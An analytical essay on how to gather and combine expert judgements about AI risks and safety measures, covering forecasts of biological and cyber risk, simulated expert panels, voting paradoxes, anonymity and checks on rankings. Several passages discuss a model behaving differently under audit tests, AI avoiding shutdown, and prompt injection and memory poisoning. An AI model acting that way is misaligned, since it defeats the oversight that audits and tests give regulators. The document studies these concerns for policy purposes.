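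The superforecasters' results resembled those of the experts. In the institute's 2022 tournament, by contrast, superforecasters generally gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than the specialists did, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* But those specialists were a weak comparison group. According to *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, they were 12 graduate students, selected because they already worried about existential risks. The 2025 panel was larger and better qualified, and 78% of its experts had doctorates, though some came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which probably attract people who take the danger seriously.

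Agreement between the two groups is mildly reassuring because specialists know the subject, while superforecasters are used to starting from how often similar events have happened. But both groups answered the same questions with the same background information, so any errors in that information may have misled both.

Most of the panel made the same mistake. They expected AI to match the top team on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but in April 2025, within months of the survey, researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. By their own answers, the experts should then have raised their forecast for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%, but they might not have. An expert who imagines a distant ability may picture a much more powerful AI having it, and may be less alarmed when a weaker AI gains it early.

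A regulator comparing measures needs to know how many people an epidemic would kill as well as how likely it is. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, cutting the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points would save an average of 850 lives a year. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used past cases and expert judgement to model attacks by a single terrorist. It estimated that one advance in AI might raise the annual risk from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. At that size, the same safeguards would save about 17,000 lives a year. The forecasts are consistent with either death toll because forecasters were asked about epidemics with "more than 100,000" deaths.

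The format of the question can also affect experts' estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT Delphi study, experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% over five years even with mitigations. That is about 2.5% a year, six times the biorisk panel's 0.4%. The MIT category was much broader, which could explain the gap by itself, but the 100-point form may also have mattered, since anyone who used whole points could not give a chance between zero and 1%. For rare events, organisers should let experts give answers such as "1 in 2,000".

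### When measures overlap

The forecast fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is for two safeguards combined. Williams and colleagues also charted forecasts for separate safeguards. A regulator who can adopt only one would need the separate forecasts, because the combined figure doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes.

In the first of two invented cases, either of two safeguards alone would bring the risk down to 0.7%. If they work independently, each leaves 56% of the risk in place, and together they leave 56% of 56% of the original risk, which is about 0.39%. In the second case, one safeguard alone would bring the risk to 0.45% and the other to 1.1%. Together they would bring it to about 0.40%, again assuming independence. The joint results are almost the same, but in the second case a regulator who chose only the weaker safeguard would reduce the risk very little.

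Safeguards may also overlap. If audits and incident reporting catch the same problems, the second adds little. A pair can also remove more risk than the independent calculation predicts, for instance if a filter pushes attackers towards a route that a second safeguard blocks. Adding up separate estimates therefore generally gives the wrong answer. In the first invented case, each safeguard removes 0.55 percentage points alone, and subtracting the sum, 1.1 points, would leave a risk of 0.15%.

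Experts cannot feasibly estimate the effect of every combination of measures, since a regulator choosing four measures from thirty has 27,405 possible sets. They can instead consider one addition at a time. They first estimate how much risk each measure would remove alone, and the organiser selects the one that removes the most. They then estimate how much each remaining measure would remove with that one in place, and the process repeats. Choosing four measures this way takes 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 = 114 estimates from each expert. The procedure can miss a pair of measures that works only together, so the organiser should first ask the experts to name any such pairs and treat each pair as one option.

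### Breaking an attack into steps

Few people have a feel for the difference between 0.4% and 1.25%. Risk modellers try to make the task easier by splitting a harm into parts that experts can judge separately, then calculating the total. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for the non-profit SaferAI. They built nine models of cyberattacks, from simple phishing to state espionage, each with the same structure:

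expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of completing each step, because the attacker has to complete them all. Murray and colleagues used records and expert review to estimate each part for attackers without AI. They then estimated how each part would change if attackers had AI of a given ability, measured by the hardest task the AI could solve on standard security tests.

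The models measure how much risk AI adds. To estimate how much risk a measure removes, an organiser could change the part of the model that the measure affects. In a hypothetical example, 100 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year. An attack must get through four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so 6.25% of attacks succeed. Each success causes $200,000 in damage, so expected damage is $12.5 million a year. A filter that lowers the chance of success at one step from 50% to 30% would cut damage to $7.5 million. Better policing that drives a quarter of the groups out of business would cut it to about $9.4 million. Both measures together would cut it to about $5.6 million, saving $6.9 million, which is less than the $8.1 million total of their separate savings.

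Multiplying the chances of each step gives the right result only if experts estimate each chance on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has four steps, and half of the groups are skilled enough to complete them all while the other half always fail at the first. Across all the groups, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives 6.25%, but half of all attacks actually succeed. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the answers are then 50%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which multiply to the correct 50%. Strictly, an expert should consider all the earlier steps, but Murray and colleagues mention only the previous one, a shortcut they acknowledge leaves the model incomplete.

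For the human estimates they followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The workload may be one reason so few agreed. The panel worked on a single model, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. It had ten parts and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a reason, and then do a second round. Murray and colleagues say such a process takes weeks or months.

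Even a careful panel made mistakes. One expert gave a value a third of the starting figure, which would mean that AI made attackers less effective. The expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answers for every level of AI ability. Answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as someone who took the others' views seriously might. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8. Some experts were evidently much surer of themselves than others when they disagreed with the group, though the test can't show who was right.

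To combine the answers, a computer picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this thousands of times. Using one expert at a time preserves that person's overall outlook, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very bad totals. The method gives every expert equal weight and works like a mean. The average damage was above the range that held the middle half of the simulated outcomes because a minority of extreme outcomes pulled it up. A regulator who used the median instead would estimate much less damage.

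### Language models as simulated experts

The nine models have many parts and need thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could supply. Murray and colleagues therefore also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

For the ransomware model, the researchers could compare the simulated panel with the human one. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply through a model, and the human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. They sometimes estimated a smaller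 increase in risk for a more capable AI, which makes no sense if that AI can do everything the weaker one can.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, ran a whole Delphi study with language models, including the mediator who summarises the reasons between rounds. They first tested the panels on questions with known answers, asking them to predict how well a particular AI agent had done on a set of security tasks. Panels based on the two most advanced models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, whereas predicting the average of the other agents missed by 12 to 20. The panels lost most of their skill when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, so they were using what they knew about the systems.

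They then compared the AI panels with humans on how likely an attacker would be to create working malware with the help of AI at five levels of ability, a question without a known answer. Two panels of human experts had answered it earlier, and their answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel was 5.0 points from the first human panel, and the Claude panel was 12.8 points away.

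The GPT-5.1 panel was 5.0 points from the first human panel, so it must be at least 11.6 points from the second. An organiser who had recruited only the second human panel would have concluded that the model was far off. Nothing shows which human panel was closer to the truth, so agreement with either one is a weak test of the model's accuracy.

The model panels did less well on open-ended counts and distant dates. Lorenz and Fritz reproduced the SaferAI ransomware study and found close agreement on probabilities but not on the number of attackers or attempts. They also repeated a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. The models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half the human median, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6 for 2300.

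One disagreement between the human and simulated panels exposed an ambiguous question. The ransomware questionnaire listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the payment, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the two multiplied together, $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. Running a model panel first is an inexpensive way to find such an ambiguity, which a human organiser could miss until the study was over. The improved match is weaker evidence of accuracy, because Lorenz and Fritz looked for a fault in a question where the panels disagreed and would have missed a faulty question on which they happened to agree.

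Giving the simulated experts invented backgrounds added little variety. In the first round, experts with different backgrounds on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while experts with the same background on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between backgrounds fell to 0.5 points and the gap between models to 4.4. Five simulated experts on one model are much closer to one expert asked five times than to a panel of five. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models.

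A simulated panel is easy to rerun. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice measurements published after the original study, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. After a new audit law, an organiser could get updated estimates within a day without calling the experts back. But these tests concern the size of risks, and neither group has tested whether simulated panels can judge how much risk a safety measure removes.

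### Are the numbers too precise?

A median estimate of 1.25% from 46 experts may simply be the midpoint between one expert's 1% and another's 1.5%, because the median of an even number of answers is the average of the middle two. Critics of quantified judgement worry that policymakers will treat such a number as a fact, set thresholds by it, and forget how it arose. Murray and colleagues share part of this concern and advise against using the exact figures from their cyber models for decisions at this stage.

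Risk modelers publish the figures anyway, because others can correct a number more easily than a vague phrase. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will increase damage "significantly", which is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly statistics show no change, its builders know they have to revise it. Critics can also say which step of a published model they dispute and by how much.

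The reply is strongest where harm is frequent. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. They reported nearly $21 billion for 2025. Once the FBI publishes its 2026 total, anyone can check the forecasts against it. The reply is much weaker for an epidemic with an annual chance of 0.3% or 1.5%, because years without an epidemic are weak evidence about how likely one is, though critics can still correct the reasoning behind the estimates.

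A stated range needs to cover both slow and rapid AI progress, because the risk can differ greatly between them. In the same survey, the median expert put the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Suppose measure A would halve the risk if progress is slow but do nothing if it is rapid, while measure B would remove a tenth of the risk if progress is rapid but do nothing if it is slow. A would remove 0.04 percentage points under slow progress and B would remove 0.1 under rapid progress, so B is the better choice if the chance of rapid progress is above about 29%. A single pooled figure for each measure would hide the assumed chance of rapid progress. If the organiser publishes separate estimates for slow and rapid progress, a regulator can apply her own view of how fast AI is moving and change her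 choice when that view changes.

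## What happens to the experts' reasons under each method?

In the panel of five, suppose measure A is third-party audits and measure B is a duty to report incidents. Experts 4 and 5 both ranked audits last because they think a model may behave differently when auditors test it, so a dangerous model could pass. The regulator sees that two experts ranked audits last, but not why. Their reason may be more useful to her than their rankings, because it suggests a way to improve audits, such as having auditors examine records of real use as well as running tests.

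### One argument under four methods

In an anonymous ranking, Experts 1, 2 and 3 never see the argument made by Experts 4 and 5, so they can't answer it or be persuaded by it. The argument affects the result only by leading Experts 4 and 5 to rank audits last, which puts reporting ahead of audits by mean rank but not by Kemeny's rule. The result would be the same if they had ranked audits last because they misread the question or disliked auditing firms. A comment box would preserve the argument, and the organiser could publish it beside the list, but the rules for combining rankings don't use comments.

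If the experts meet, Expert 4 can explain the problem to everyone at once, and she would need to persuade only one colleague to change the result. If Expert 3 moved audits from first to last, audits would fall from first to last under Kemeny's rule and from second to third by mean rank. Or a colleague might suggest the audit of real-use records, which Experts 4 and 5 might rank higher. But somebody has to raise the argument first, and groups often overlook what only a few members think. Readers who weren't in the room depend on the minutes. If the final statement is only that audits should be rigorous, those readers can't tell that anyone doubted the tests.

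In a Delphi study, Experts 4 and 5 write down their argument, and the organiser shares it with the whole panel, without their names, before the next round. A summary such as "Two experts doubt the tests" leaves out their reasons, while a full paragraph might change the others' minds. If the organiser asks only the outliers for explanations, Experts 4 and 5 have to defend their distrust of the tests, but the other three never have to explain why they trust them.

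Probability estimates reduce each expert's argument to a number. Suppose audits would cut the annual chance of a serious accident from 5% to 2% if tests show how a model behaves in use, and would otherwise do nothing. Expert 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that tests do show this, and Expert 4 thinks there is a 20% chance, so they estimate the risk with audits at 2.3% and 4.4%. The organiser can't work out Expert 4's argument from the 4.4%, because someone who trusts the tests but expects four companies in five to evade them could give the same figure. If she asks separately for the chance that tests are reliable, she can see that the experts disagree about it. When researchers learn more about how models behave under test, she can update that one number and recalculate the risk.

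### Agreeing on the premises and rejecting the conclusion

Counting votes can also hide reasons that experts share. For example, a vote count may not show that three experts agree that audits work only if auditors get real access to a company's models and can detect the danger once they have it.

| | Auditors get real access | Auditors can detect the danger | Audits work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former auditor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
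| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A majority of experts can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them, even when each expert is consistent. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already found it in courts, where two of three judges can find that a contract existed, and two that the defendant broke it, yet two vote that the defendant isn't liable.

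The group rejects audits if it decides by its votes on the conclusion, but approves them if it decides by its votes on the premises. Deciding by the premises is attractive to a regulator who has to justify her decisions, because companies and courts can challenge a reason more easily than a count of votes. But it can produce a decision that nobody wants. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would be effective, and that they could bear the loss of pay. But each employee rejects one of these premises, so all three vote against the guard. If they decided by the premises, they would buy it anyway.

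Neither procedure is always more accurate. Suppose each of three experts is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If audits work, the group correctly endorses them 61% of the time by voting on the premises, and just under half the time by voting on the conclusion. If auditors get access but can't detect the danger, the group wrongly endorses audits 17% of the time by voting on the premises, and 11% by voting on the conclusion. Voting on the premises therefore makes more sense when rejecting a good measure would be worse than endorsing a bad one.

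It also gives experts a reason to misreport their views. The engineer in the table is sure that audits won't work. If he falsely says that auditors won't get access either, the majority view on access changes and the group rejects audits.

A better voting rule won't remove the difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, when questions are linked as these are, no rule can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always produce a complete and consistent group view, decide each question only by the answers to that question, respect unanimous answers, and avoid always copying the same person. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows from this result. A group can stay consistent by letting earlier decisions constrain later ones, but then the order of the questions can change the outcome.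 If the three experts vote first on access and then on whether audits work, the group must conclude that auditors can't detect the danger, although two of the three believe they can.

A court needs one verdict with consistent reasons, but a panel advising a regulator doesn't, so the organiser can publish the whole table. The regulator would then see that the lawyer and the engineer reject audits for different reasons, and that a legal right of access would resolve the lawyer's objection. With that right in place, audits would win by two votes to one. If the three experts had only ranked audits against incident reporting, the regulator would have seen two of them put audits second and might have dropped audits.

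The table works only if experts agree on which premises matter. An expert who thinks audits make companies more careful even if auditors rarely find anything could answer "no" to the second question and still support audits. The organiser should therefore ask each expert, before the vote, what would have to be true for the measure to work.

### What each method keeps

The comparison below assumes the usual form of each method. An organiser can recover many of the missing reasons by also asking experts for a few written sentences.

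| | Anonymous ranking | Group discussion | Delphi study | Probability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the measures | Yes | Only if the group ranks or votes | Yes, for every round | Yes, calculated from the estimates |
| Strength of preference | Roughly, from how many measures lie between two others | Members hear it, but minutes rarely show it | Yes if experts rate, roughly if they rank | Yes, in percentage points |
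| Uncertainty | No, since a tie can mean equal or unsure | In words | In comments | Yes, if experts give ranges |
| Conditions ("only if enforced") | No | Yes, if the minutes include them | In comments | Only if the question names them |
| Dependence between measures | No | Yes, if someone raises it | In comments | Only if experts estimate measures together |
| Minority arguments | Only as places in the rankings | Only if someone speaks up | Yes, if the organiser passes them on | Only as numbers, unless experts add reasons |
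| Who said what | No | Yes, to those present | Only to the organiser | Usually only to the organiser |

A probability can express two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the difference with a die. You know that at least one face has a star and that as many as four could. The chance of rolling a star is then between 1/6 and 4/6, and any single figure hides how little you know about the die. When Expert 4 says there is a 20% chance that tests are reliable, she may have evidence that one test in five works, or hardly any evidence. Asking for the lowest and highest figures she could defend would show which. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance rather than randomness, which would make it worth asking experts for this range as well as a single figure.

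### Asking for reasons as well as ratings

In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, the comments affected how the ratings should be interpreted. A specialist they consulted thought that audits need risk thresholds and a ban on deploying models that fail. An expert who agrees could rate audits highly by assuming that both conditions hold, or poorly by assuming that neither does. Uuk and colleagues would have had no reason, from the percentages alone, to warn that the survey might overestimate the measures' practical effect.

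Uuk and colleagues could only guess why the experts' top-ten lists ordered the measures differently from their ratings. A sentence from each expert about her top ten would probably have settled the question.

Asking for a reason with every answer would be too much work. The survey's 76 experts each gave 108 ratings, so even 20 words per rating would have produced about 164,000 words. Asking each expert to explain only their first and last choices would have produced 152 short explanations, including the argument of Experts 4 and 5.

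Interviews collect far more reasoning but make comparison harder. *The 2025 Peregrine Report* (MxSchons, 2025) asked 48 experts from AI companies, government institutes and research organisations which interventions would have a substantial impact over the next two years if money and talent were unlimited. The experts had to name projects that would make them feel substantially better about humanity's prospects with transformative AI. The interviews produced 208 proposals in eight areas, from technical research to crisis preparedness.

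An open question let these experts suggest measures that no survey organiser had thought of. But with unlimited money, they did not have to choose among measures, as a regulator with staff for only four would. No one could have compared every pair of proposals afterwards either, since 208 proposals make 21,528 pairs. MxSchons prepared the material for a retreat where senior participants stress-tested and prioritised the proposals. This order makes sense because the participants could see what a proposal involved before judging it. But they could miss the experts' original reasons if the summaries left them out, so an organiser who copies the design should let each interviewee check the description of her own proposal.

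Written reasons can also reveal disagreement behind similar forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions, but that forecasters who agreed on the direction often disagreed deeply about why. Some explained high company valuations and the rapid building of data centres as a financial bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenues enormously without adding staff. Forecasters with these opposing explanations would react in opposite ways to the same news and would probably want different safety measures.

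*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* goes further, arguing that forecasters' reasons are often worth more than their final numbers and that the usual practices and incentives of forecasting waste most of that value. The post also presents a forecasting system built around explained reasoning, so it is partly promotional. Its argument is still stronger for safety measures than for most forecasts, because readers can check a ranking of safety measures mainly by examining the reasons for it. A forecast of next year's cybercrime losses is useful without its reasons, since events will soon show whether it was right.

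Experts' reasons can take a long time to read. The institute's panel has written 1.7 million words of explanation, which would take one person about 113 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Publishing comments next to the figures helps, because readers can look up only those they need. MIT's website on AI risks, for example, shows the full spread of experts' probabilities for each risk with their commentary.

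### Why experts disagree

Two experts can give audits the same low rank even though one has weighed the case for audits and the other has never heard it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests that the second situation is common. Field asked 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning about their knowledge of AI safety and their views on nine statements. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as their own survival. The respondents least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe.

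Field concludes that better explanations of AI safety should start from clear concepts. That may be right, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to learn them. Only 10% of the 1,090 people invited replied, and most of the safety researchers, about ten people, came from a fellowship in which Field took part.

The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always switch AI off, and academics averaged 2.93.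 Experts 4 and 5 probably belong to the second cluster, because a tool without goals has no obvious motive to behave well only during a test, though training could still teach it to treat tests differently.

If an organiser recruits mostly from one cluster, many of her experts will share a set of beliefs, and their votes will be less independent than they look. She can ask a few of Field's questions at the start and report the ranking for each cluster separately. But the clusters are loose. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements.

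Better evidence would reduce only some disagreements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down opinions about AI from guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises behind each conclusion into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. In the debates about human extinction and about jobs, the two sides differed mostly over forecasts and causal claims. In the debate about AI companions, they differed more over values and definitions, such as whether a relationship with a machine counts as genuine human connection.

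One of their comparisons involves both kinds of disagreement. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the labour market will recover without government action, which economists can study, and whether the change is worth the instability it brings, which economists can't settle. A panel split the same way might rank a retraining programme high or low for either reason, and the regulator would want to know which before she paid for more research.

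The same analysis found that the arguments for 76% of the 1,943 conclusions relied on at least one premise that the speaker had left out. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises but only about two-thirds of their causal claims. Experts 1, 2 and 3 may likewise be relying on the unstated claim that passing a test shows how a model will behave in use. Asking them "what would have to be true for audits to fail?" might draw out this claim even if asking for "your reasons" did not.

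The language models filled in the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker meant to be coherent, and two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. An organiser could use similar tools to sort the comments from a large panel, but should send each inferred premise back to the expert to confirm. Koçak and colleagues couldn't do this with podcast guests, and they note that what people say may not match the private reasoning behind their opinions.

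### Looking for the question that divides the sides

An adversarial collaboration brings together people who disagree and has them work out what evidence would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change at least one side's view. For example, suppose Expert 1 is 90% sure that audit tests show how a model behaves in use, and Expert 4 is 20% sure. Their crux might be whether, by 2028, researchers will document a model that passed an independent audit and then caused the harm that the auditors had tested for.

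| | Expert 1 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this happens | 10% | 60% |
| Confidence in tests now | 90% | 20% |
| Confidence if it happens | 54% | 10% |
| Confidence if it doesn't | 94% | 35% |

The gap between them is now 70 points. It would shrink to 44 if researchers documented such a case and to 59 if they didn't. Each row follows from the others, because an expert's present confidence must equal the average of her two possible future confidences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

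Questions whose answers would change an expert's mind are harder to find. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2023 project in which 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public rather than the sceptics' arguments.

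One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That answer also depends on tests, so someone who shares the view of Experts 4 and 5 would not be very reassured if the testers found nothing.

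Each side understood the other's arguments well enough to summarise them, but they mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were about research on aligning AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. These differences reflected broader assumptions. The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly, and the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans has often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

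This suggests that experts may not converge even after they hear each other's reasons. Scholars in other fields report more changes of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% gave more complicated answers, often that each theory had become more precise. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which a panel on extinction or on untried safety laws cannot do.

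Even if the experts don't agree, the organiser learns which questions matter. She may also find that the sides disagree less about action than about risk. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Two people with such different forecasts might rank thirty measures in much the same order.

### Names and anonymity

The Forecasting Research Institute took care to hide who had said what in its collaboration, and converted every quotation to American English so that spelling wouldn't identify anyone. Experts on AI safety often have good reasons to want anonymity. An employee could lose her job for saying that outside auditors would miss the dangers in her company's models. An official may disagree with her minister, and an academic may depend on a grant from a company whose product she distrusts. Without anonymity,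 such people would probably decline to take part or give cautious answers, and the organiser would lose the candid views of the experts who know most about how audits go wrong in practice.

Anonymity also protects people with something to gain. If an anonymous comment says that audits delay products and catch nothing, readers can't tell whether it came from a former auditor or from a company facing its first audit. They can't ask the commenter for an example, and the commenter faces no consequences if the claim is careless. They also can't tell whether five similar comments came from five independent people or from one department.

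The organiser can recover some of this accountability without publishing names. She can give each expert a permanent code number, so that readers can see which comments came from the same person and researchers can later compare each person's forecasts with events. She can also ask experts for their financial interests and publish these beside their comments. On a small panel, though, even a general label can identify somebody. In the second round of the European study by Ojanen and colleagues, labelling comments by sector would have identified the only participant from industry to anyone who knew who was taking part.

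Reasons are harder to anonymise than rankings. Many experts could have put audits last, but perhaps only one could describe how a particular company prepared its model for a test. If the organiser removes such details, the argument may become less convincing. It is better to let each expert decide, for each reason, whether to sign it, publish it without a name, or show it only to the regulator. Experts will tend to sign the reasons that carry no risk for them, so the regulator should read the others with particular care.

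## How can a ranking be checked when there are no outcomes?

An expert's reasons can persuade a regulator and still be wrong. She can't wait decades for outcomes, but she can test parts of a ranking now. The weakest check is to ask the same experts again, and a better one is to ask different experts. She can also compare the ranking with whatever records exist, which adds evidence from outside the panels. The strongest check is to have experts forecast the result of an experiment before anyone knows it.

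### Asking the same experts again

Suppose the organiser sends the same thirty measures to the same experts a month later, in a new random order, and one expert's second ranking reverses 87 of the 435 pairs. If there is a true order and nothing relevant changed in that month, she got each of those 87 pairs wrong once. Her two rankings therefore contain at least 87 errors in total, so on average each is wrong about at least 10% of the pairs.

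When an expert ranks the same measures in two different months, the differences between her rankings put a minimum on her error but not a maximum. If she holds the same false belief both times, she can give the same wrong ranking twice, so consistency rules out only careless answers.

It is hard to choose when to ask the experts again. After a few days they may repeat their answers from memory, but after a year they may have good reasons to change their minds, because AI will have changed. Resampling the panel can't replace asking again, since it reuses the one answer that each expert gave. The organiser should also compare the two combined lists, because random changes by individuals partly cancel out and the order that the regulator uses may hardly change.

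Parry and colleagues came close to such a test when they surveyed 65 of their 77 forecasters again after three months. Asked about the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, 30 gave the same answer as before, 26 gave a lower one and nine gave a higher one. But by then the forecasters had learned the results of a relevant laboratory trial and seen one another's forecasts, so their changes could reflect second thoughts, new evidence or the influence of the group.

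### Asking a second panel

A second panel can show whether the first ranking depended on who was invited. If two panels answer the same question and one ranks audits first while the other ranks them twentieth, at least one is badly wrong. This comparison works only if the question is identical. RAND's panel and the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues appeared to disagree about mandatory audits, but only one group was told to assume that the law would pass.

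Agreement between panels is harder to interpret than disagreement. In the earlier example, each panel has 51 experts who are each right 60% of the time and have a 30% chance of repeating the conclusion of one influential paper. Two such panels relying on the same paper would give the same verdict on a yes-or-no question about 91% of the time, although each panel would be right only 65% of the time. If the experts were fully independent, the two panels would agree about 87% of the time, but each would be right 93% of the time. An organiser who judged the panels by how often they agreed would therefore prefer the less accurate pair.

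She can reduce this danger by recruiting the second panel from people who read different things, such as accident investigators from aviation or auditors from banking. Splitting one mailing list at random doesn't help, because both halves will share the same sources.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divided forecasters into groups that couldn't communicate and rewarded each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly should do best by working out the truth.

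The first test of the method, in June 2021, used questions whose answers would become known. The 1,284 participants, recruited online, forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group expected to be scored against the real outcomes, a second expected to be scored on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third expected no score. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did equally well and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of answers, the first group did slightly better.

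Karger and colleagues then used the method on a question much like the regulator's. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first with no new policy and then for each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, assuming it took effect immediately. The difference between the estimates with and without a policy was its estimated effect, and these effects gave a ranking. The teams' estimates converged, and Karger and colleagues judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight.

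That judgement was possible because researchers later studied the pandemic policies. Before such studies exist, two teams can score well by making the same mistake, or by both giving the first figure they find in a web search. Karger and colleagues argue that including forecasters known for hard work discourages this shortcut, because a lazy answer would not match the careful ones.

The method can also discourage an expert from using something only she knows. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact she knows, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%, so she can safely rely on it. If each has a 1% chance, they all miss it about 60% of the time. In that case, a lawyer who alone knows that auditors have no right to enter a company's offices would score better by ignoring this. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the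 method to judge how much various measures would reduce risks to humanity's survival, where such uncommon knowledge could matter a great deal.

### Comparing a ranking with incomplete records

The most detailed comparison of an expert ranking in AI with records of real events covers the list of risks for language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. The 2026 list combines a survey of about 29 practitioners, weighted 0.75, with incident data, weighted 0.25. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* describes how two members of the project built the incident ranking. They gathered reports from three databases of software vulnerabilities and one of AI-related harms, used language models to sort 6,639 of the reports into 20 candidate risks, and adjusted the counts for the models' sorting errors.

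They measured agreement between the two rankings with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It came to 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data can't exclude agreement by luck alone. The two rankings differed most on five risks:

| Risk | Place in practitioners' ranking | Place in incident ranking |
|---|---|---|
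| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 |
| Planting false material in an agent's memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the tools that agents use | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Deliberate abuse of language models | 17 | 8 |

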